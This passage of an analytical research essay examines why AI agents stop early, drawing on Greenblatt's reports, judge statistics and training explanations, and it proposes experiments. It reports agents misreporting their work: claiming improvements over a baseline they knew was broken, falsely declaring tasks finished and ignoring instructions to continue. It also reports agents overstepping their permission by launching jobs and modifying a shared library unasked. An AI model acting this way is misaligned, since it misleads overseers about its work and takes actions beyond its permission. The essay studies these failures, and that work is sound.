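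Far more often, in 82.5% of the runs, the judge found that an agent had identified a serious flaw in its work and submitted it anyway. In one energy forecasting project, the agent wrote in its own review that its baseline was almost certainly broken and that its main finding was therefore uninterpretable. It could have added a better baseline with a one-line change, but instead it opened its abstract by claiming a 22.4% improvement over the broken one. A shortage of time is unlikely to explain this, since the fix was so small.

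The opposite error was also common. In 162 runs (20.2%), the judge found that an agent had persisted with a failed approach when it should have changed its plan. This category is as uncertain as premature termination, so the difference between their counts (162 and 129) means little. Both errors can occur in the same run if an agent spends most of its time on a failed approach and then gives up on the rest of the task.

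### Greenblatt's account of a drive to stop

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt complains that models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. He sees this mostly on large tasks and on tasks whose results are hard to check. Elsewhere he has described a "drive to stop early" in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He says the models invent poor reasons to stop, skip large parts of a task and disobey instructions to continue. He doubts that they are aware of this.

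In his most striking cases, Greenblatt gave a model specific conditions for stopping. The model checked them, found that they were not met, and stopped anyway with an excuse. It stopped after a period without progress, but would have made more if it had continued. These cases differ from those in which an agent overrates its work, because the model's own check showed that the task was unfinished.

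His evidence is his own experience with these models, without counts or a comparison group. He also uses them for unusually long tasks on which he wants them to pursue small gains. His account is still useful because few published tests include an explicit instruction to continue and record whether the agent obeys it.

Greenblatt's account conflicts in part with Anthropic's. He often saw Opus 4.5 stop just before it ran out of context, whereas Anthropic reports that this behaviour had largely or entirely disappeared. Anthropic's harness could have hidden some early stops, since its second agent sent unfinished work back. The tasks and prompts also differed, so both reports could be accurate.

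### Explanations from training

#### Length penalties

Greenblatt's first explanation is that developers penalize long attempts, and the model learns a general tendency to stop that overrides instructions. As calculated earlier, a length penalty on every attempt, including failed ones, can reward failing quickly. He is more concerned about a mismatch between training and use. Training tasks are usually shorter than his, and the further progress he wants is harder to measure than an attempt's length.

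A model trained with a penalty of 0.001 per turn, for example, would not take 100 more turns for an improvement of 5 percentage points. A user's request to continue would not change this if training applied the same penalty whatever the prompt said. The experiments with BudgetMix and with rewards tied to a stated budget suggest that models can learn to adjust their effort when training varies the limit.

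If a penalty on turns or tokens causes early stopping, agents should stop when the remaining gain looks small for the number of turns it needs. That fits the stops after a period without progress, and Greenblatt's observation that Opus 4.6 often stops well before its context is full. It does not explain why Sonnet 4.5 worked normally when it had a larger window that it could not use, because such a penalty does not depend on the size of the window. It also does not explain why models falsely claim that the work is done. That needs another cause, such as a grader that rewards a confident report.

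#### Training that ends at the context limit

Greenblatt's second explanation is that developers trained the models in harnesses without compaction. If an agent scores 0 when it fills the context window, it can learn to submit just before that point, as it can with a turn cap. The habit could persist in a harness that offers compaction, even if the prompt says compaction is available, unless the model has had enough training with compaction to unlearn it.

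Cognition's remedy is the best evidence for this explanation, because the hurried endings disappeared when the context window appeared larger to the model. Greenblatt's observations of Opus 4.5 also fit, and he has seen few such stops in Opus 4.6 with a window of one million tokens. It is harder to explain why compaction didn't help Sonnet 4.5, since compaction frees space. The model tends to underestimate how many tokens it has left, so its estimate may still have put it close to the limit after compaction shortened the history.

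Explaining the stops that occur far from the limit requires a further assumption. Greenblatt suggests that the model may have learned to stop at lengths that were close to the limit in earlier training with shorter windows. A reply to him makes the related argument that nearly all training material is much shorter than the longest sessions, so models handle long sessions badly. If either explanation is right, agents will tend to stop at a certain length even if the prompt states a much larger window. Cognition found otherwise, but with an earlier model.

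Stopping before compaction may be sensible if the summary would lose essential details. Greenblatt accepts this possibility, but he would want the model to give that reason instead of claiming to be finished.

#### Unreliable decisions

An agent can also stop early by accident, even without a reward for stopping. At most points in a long task it could wrongly decide that the work is done, and one such decision ends the attempt. If it has a 1% chance of making this mistake at each of 100 points, the chance that it stops too soon is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

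Wrongly continuing after finishing has much less effect, because the agent can stop on the next turn and usually wastes only one. Greenblatt thinks accidents explain little of the early stopping he sees, partly because he has not seen agents that are unreasonably thorough. That argument is weak if the errors are independent, because an agent would have to make the same mistake many times in a row before anyone noticed. His better argument is that he still sees many early stops after telling models very explicitly to be thorough, and a model that stops just after finding its stopping conditions unmet has not simply lost track of the task.

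The harness could test whether early stops are accidental by asking the agent to decide again whenever it tries to finish. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of two wrong decisions in a row is 0.01%, and the chance of a premature stop over 100 decision points falls from 63% to about 1%. If the model instead has a stable tendency to stop at that point, it will usually give the same answer twice.

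#### Training against loops

Developers also train models not to repeat themselves. The Arctic-SWE recipe described earlier, for example, ended attempts that repeated the same tool calls. Greenblatt suggests that a model could generalise from this and leave any situation that resembles being stuck, even if more work would help. He has sometimes seen models obviously trying to avoid loops.

Loop avoidance would explain why agents stop after a period without progress, but so would a length penalty, because a stalled agent expects less from its next turns. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving an agent a history of ten failed attempts at the DeepChem bug. The ten commands would be nearly identical in one version and all different in the other, with the chance of success on the next turn kept equal across versions. Loop avoidance should produce more stops in the first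 version, while a length penalty should produce about the same number in both.

#### Notes that declare the project finished

When several agents share a project, one mistaken claim can mislead the others. Greenblatt has seen an agent finish its own part and write in the shared notes that the whole project was complete and in excellent shape. Later agents read the notes and kept this view despite some evidence against it. This can spread an early stop, but it does not explain the first false claim. Greenblatt does not know why notes that call for much more work would not spread just as easily. One possible reason is that an agent that believes the project is finished stops working, and so has fewer chances to discover that it is wrong.

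### Replies, and agents that would not stop

One reply to Greenblatt attributes much of the early stopping to pretraining, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. Stories and reports build towards an ending, and a transcript in which an agent has just solved a difficult problem may look like text that is about to end. If so, an agent should stop most often after writing something like a conclusion. The tendency should also be present before any reinforcement learning, so a developer could look for it in a version of the model from before that training.

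Another reply attributes early stopping to graders that check only part of the task, which reward an agent for stopping once that part works. The writer says such graders are common, but knows this only from what others have said. Partial grading would explain why agents skip whole sections of a task, and why Greenblatt has more trouble with work that is hard to check. It is a weaker explanation for the early stops he also sees when the agent's whole task is to improve a number it can measure itself.

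Other users have met the opposite problem. Haoxing Du, who works on AI models for weather forecasting, reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were strongly inclined to keep acting. Du once asked Opus 4.6 for a script and mentioned planning to run it on another machine. The model replied that it would check whether a processor was free, write the script and launch it. Another time, when an agent proposed a plan and asked for approval, Du answered "bye for now I'm busy", and the agent took this as permission to proceed.

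Du admits that the instructions in these two cases were not entirely clear. In a third, more serious case, a colleague's agent needed a feature that a software library lacked. It copied the library, added the feature to the main version that others used, and reinstalled it without asking, which the colleague had not wanted.

Du's explanation is that early agents gave up too easily and developers then trained them hard to keep going. The training setup could have the same effect without any deliberate correction. If no user is present during an attempt, an agent that stops to ask a question may get no answer and score 0. Training would then discourage questions, even when a real user would want the agent to ask.

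These reports do not contradict Greenblatt's, because they concern a different decision. Du's agents went ahead without permission, but none of them continued with a task after completing it or worked for hours on something hopeless. The same model could launch a job that nobody asked for and also leave out a third of a long assignment. A developer who tries to fix the omissions with a general reward for continuing could easily make the unrequested actions worse.

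Some readers also questioned whether developers should remove the tendency to stop, arguing that a system that gets tired is less dangerous than one that does not. Greenblatt tentatively disagrees. He thinks early stopping does slightly more harm on work that is difficult to check, and that it is a sign of poor training incentives in general.

#### Newer models

The reports do not show steady improvement from one model to the next. Anthropic's internal pilot users of Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than those Greenblatt describes, repeatedly complained that it hesitated too much and stopped early. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) is more favourable about Claude Fable 5. In it, Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, says that earlier models investigating a fault would report the first plausible cause and stop. He says that when he asked Fable 5 one night to keep working until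 he woke up, it worked for eight hours and made real progress.

The second account is a customer story that Anthropic published to promote the model, and Alberti had no reason to mention nights when it stopped early. The story still shows that a recent model can follow the kind of instruction that Greenblatt's models ignored. On *BABA-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 completed more cases than any other model (81.6%), but it still falsely reported completing some cases.

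### Telling the explanations apart

Outsiders know too little about how any of these models were trained to identify the cause of early stopping from training details. They can still test the possible explanations by observing the models' behaviour, because the explanations predict early stops in different situations.

| Explanation | When the agent should stop | Change that should reduce early stops |
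|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | When further gains look small for the turns they need | Say that the remaining work is short |
| Training that ended at the context limit | Near the apparent end of the window | State a larger window |
| Unreliable decisions | At any point, with roughly equal probability | Ask the agent to decide twice |
| Training against loops | After several similar actions | Make the recent actions more varied |
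| Story-like endings | After text that reads like a conclusion | Remove that text |
| Partial graders | When the easily tested parts work | Make the remaining part easy to test |
| Treating the run as a conversation | After a plan or a stage of the work | Say that no user will reply |

An experimenter could copy unfinished attempts, as in the test proposed for stated budgets, and make one change from the table in each copy. Other copies should combine changes, because an agent may stop only when it is close to its apparent limit and has also made no progress. Testing one change at a time could miss this.

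Even a clear result would show only what triggers a stop, not how the model learned to respond to that trigger. Sonnet 4.5 may have hurried because its training attempts ended at the context limit, or because Anthropic taught it to save its progress as the window filled. In either case, making the window appear larger should help. Both explanations also fit Cognition's observation that the model wrote more notes to itself near the limit and, in a few cases, spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

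To find the cause, a developer would have to train pairs of models from the same starting model, changing one part of the training within each pair. The change could be whether there is a step cost, whether reaching the context limit discards unfinished work or triggers compaction, whether repeated commands end the attempt, or whether the grader checks all or part of the task. The developer would then give every trained model tasks several times longer than those in training, with an instruction to continue until a stated condition is met. The developer should also run this test on the starting model, because the new rewards cannot have caused any early stops it makes.

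Academic groups could run this experiment on open models of the size used in the studies above. The result would show which rewards can produce the behaviour, but a model with 8 billion parameters might not generalise as Opus 4.6 does. Anthropic could get more direct evidence by running the same test on a model's training checkpoints to find when early stops became more common.
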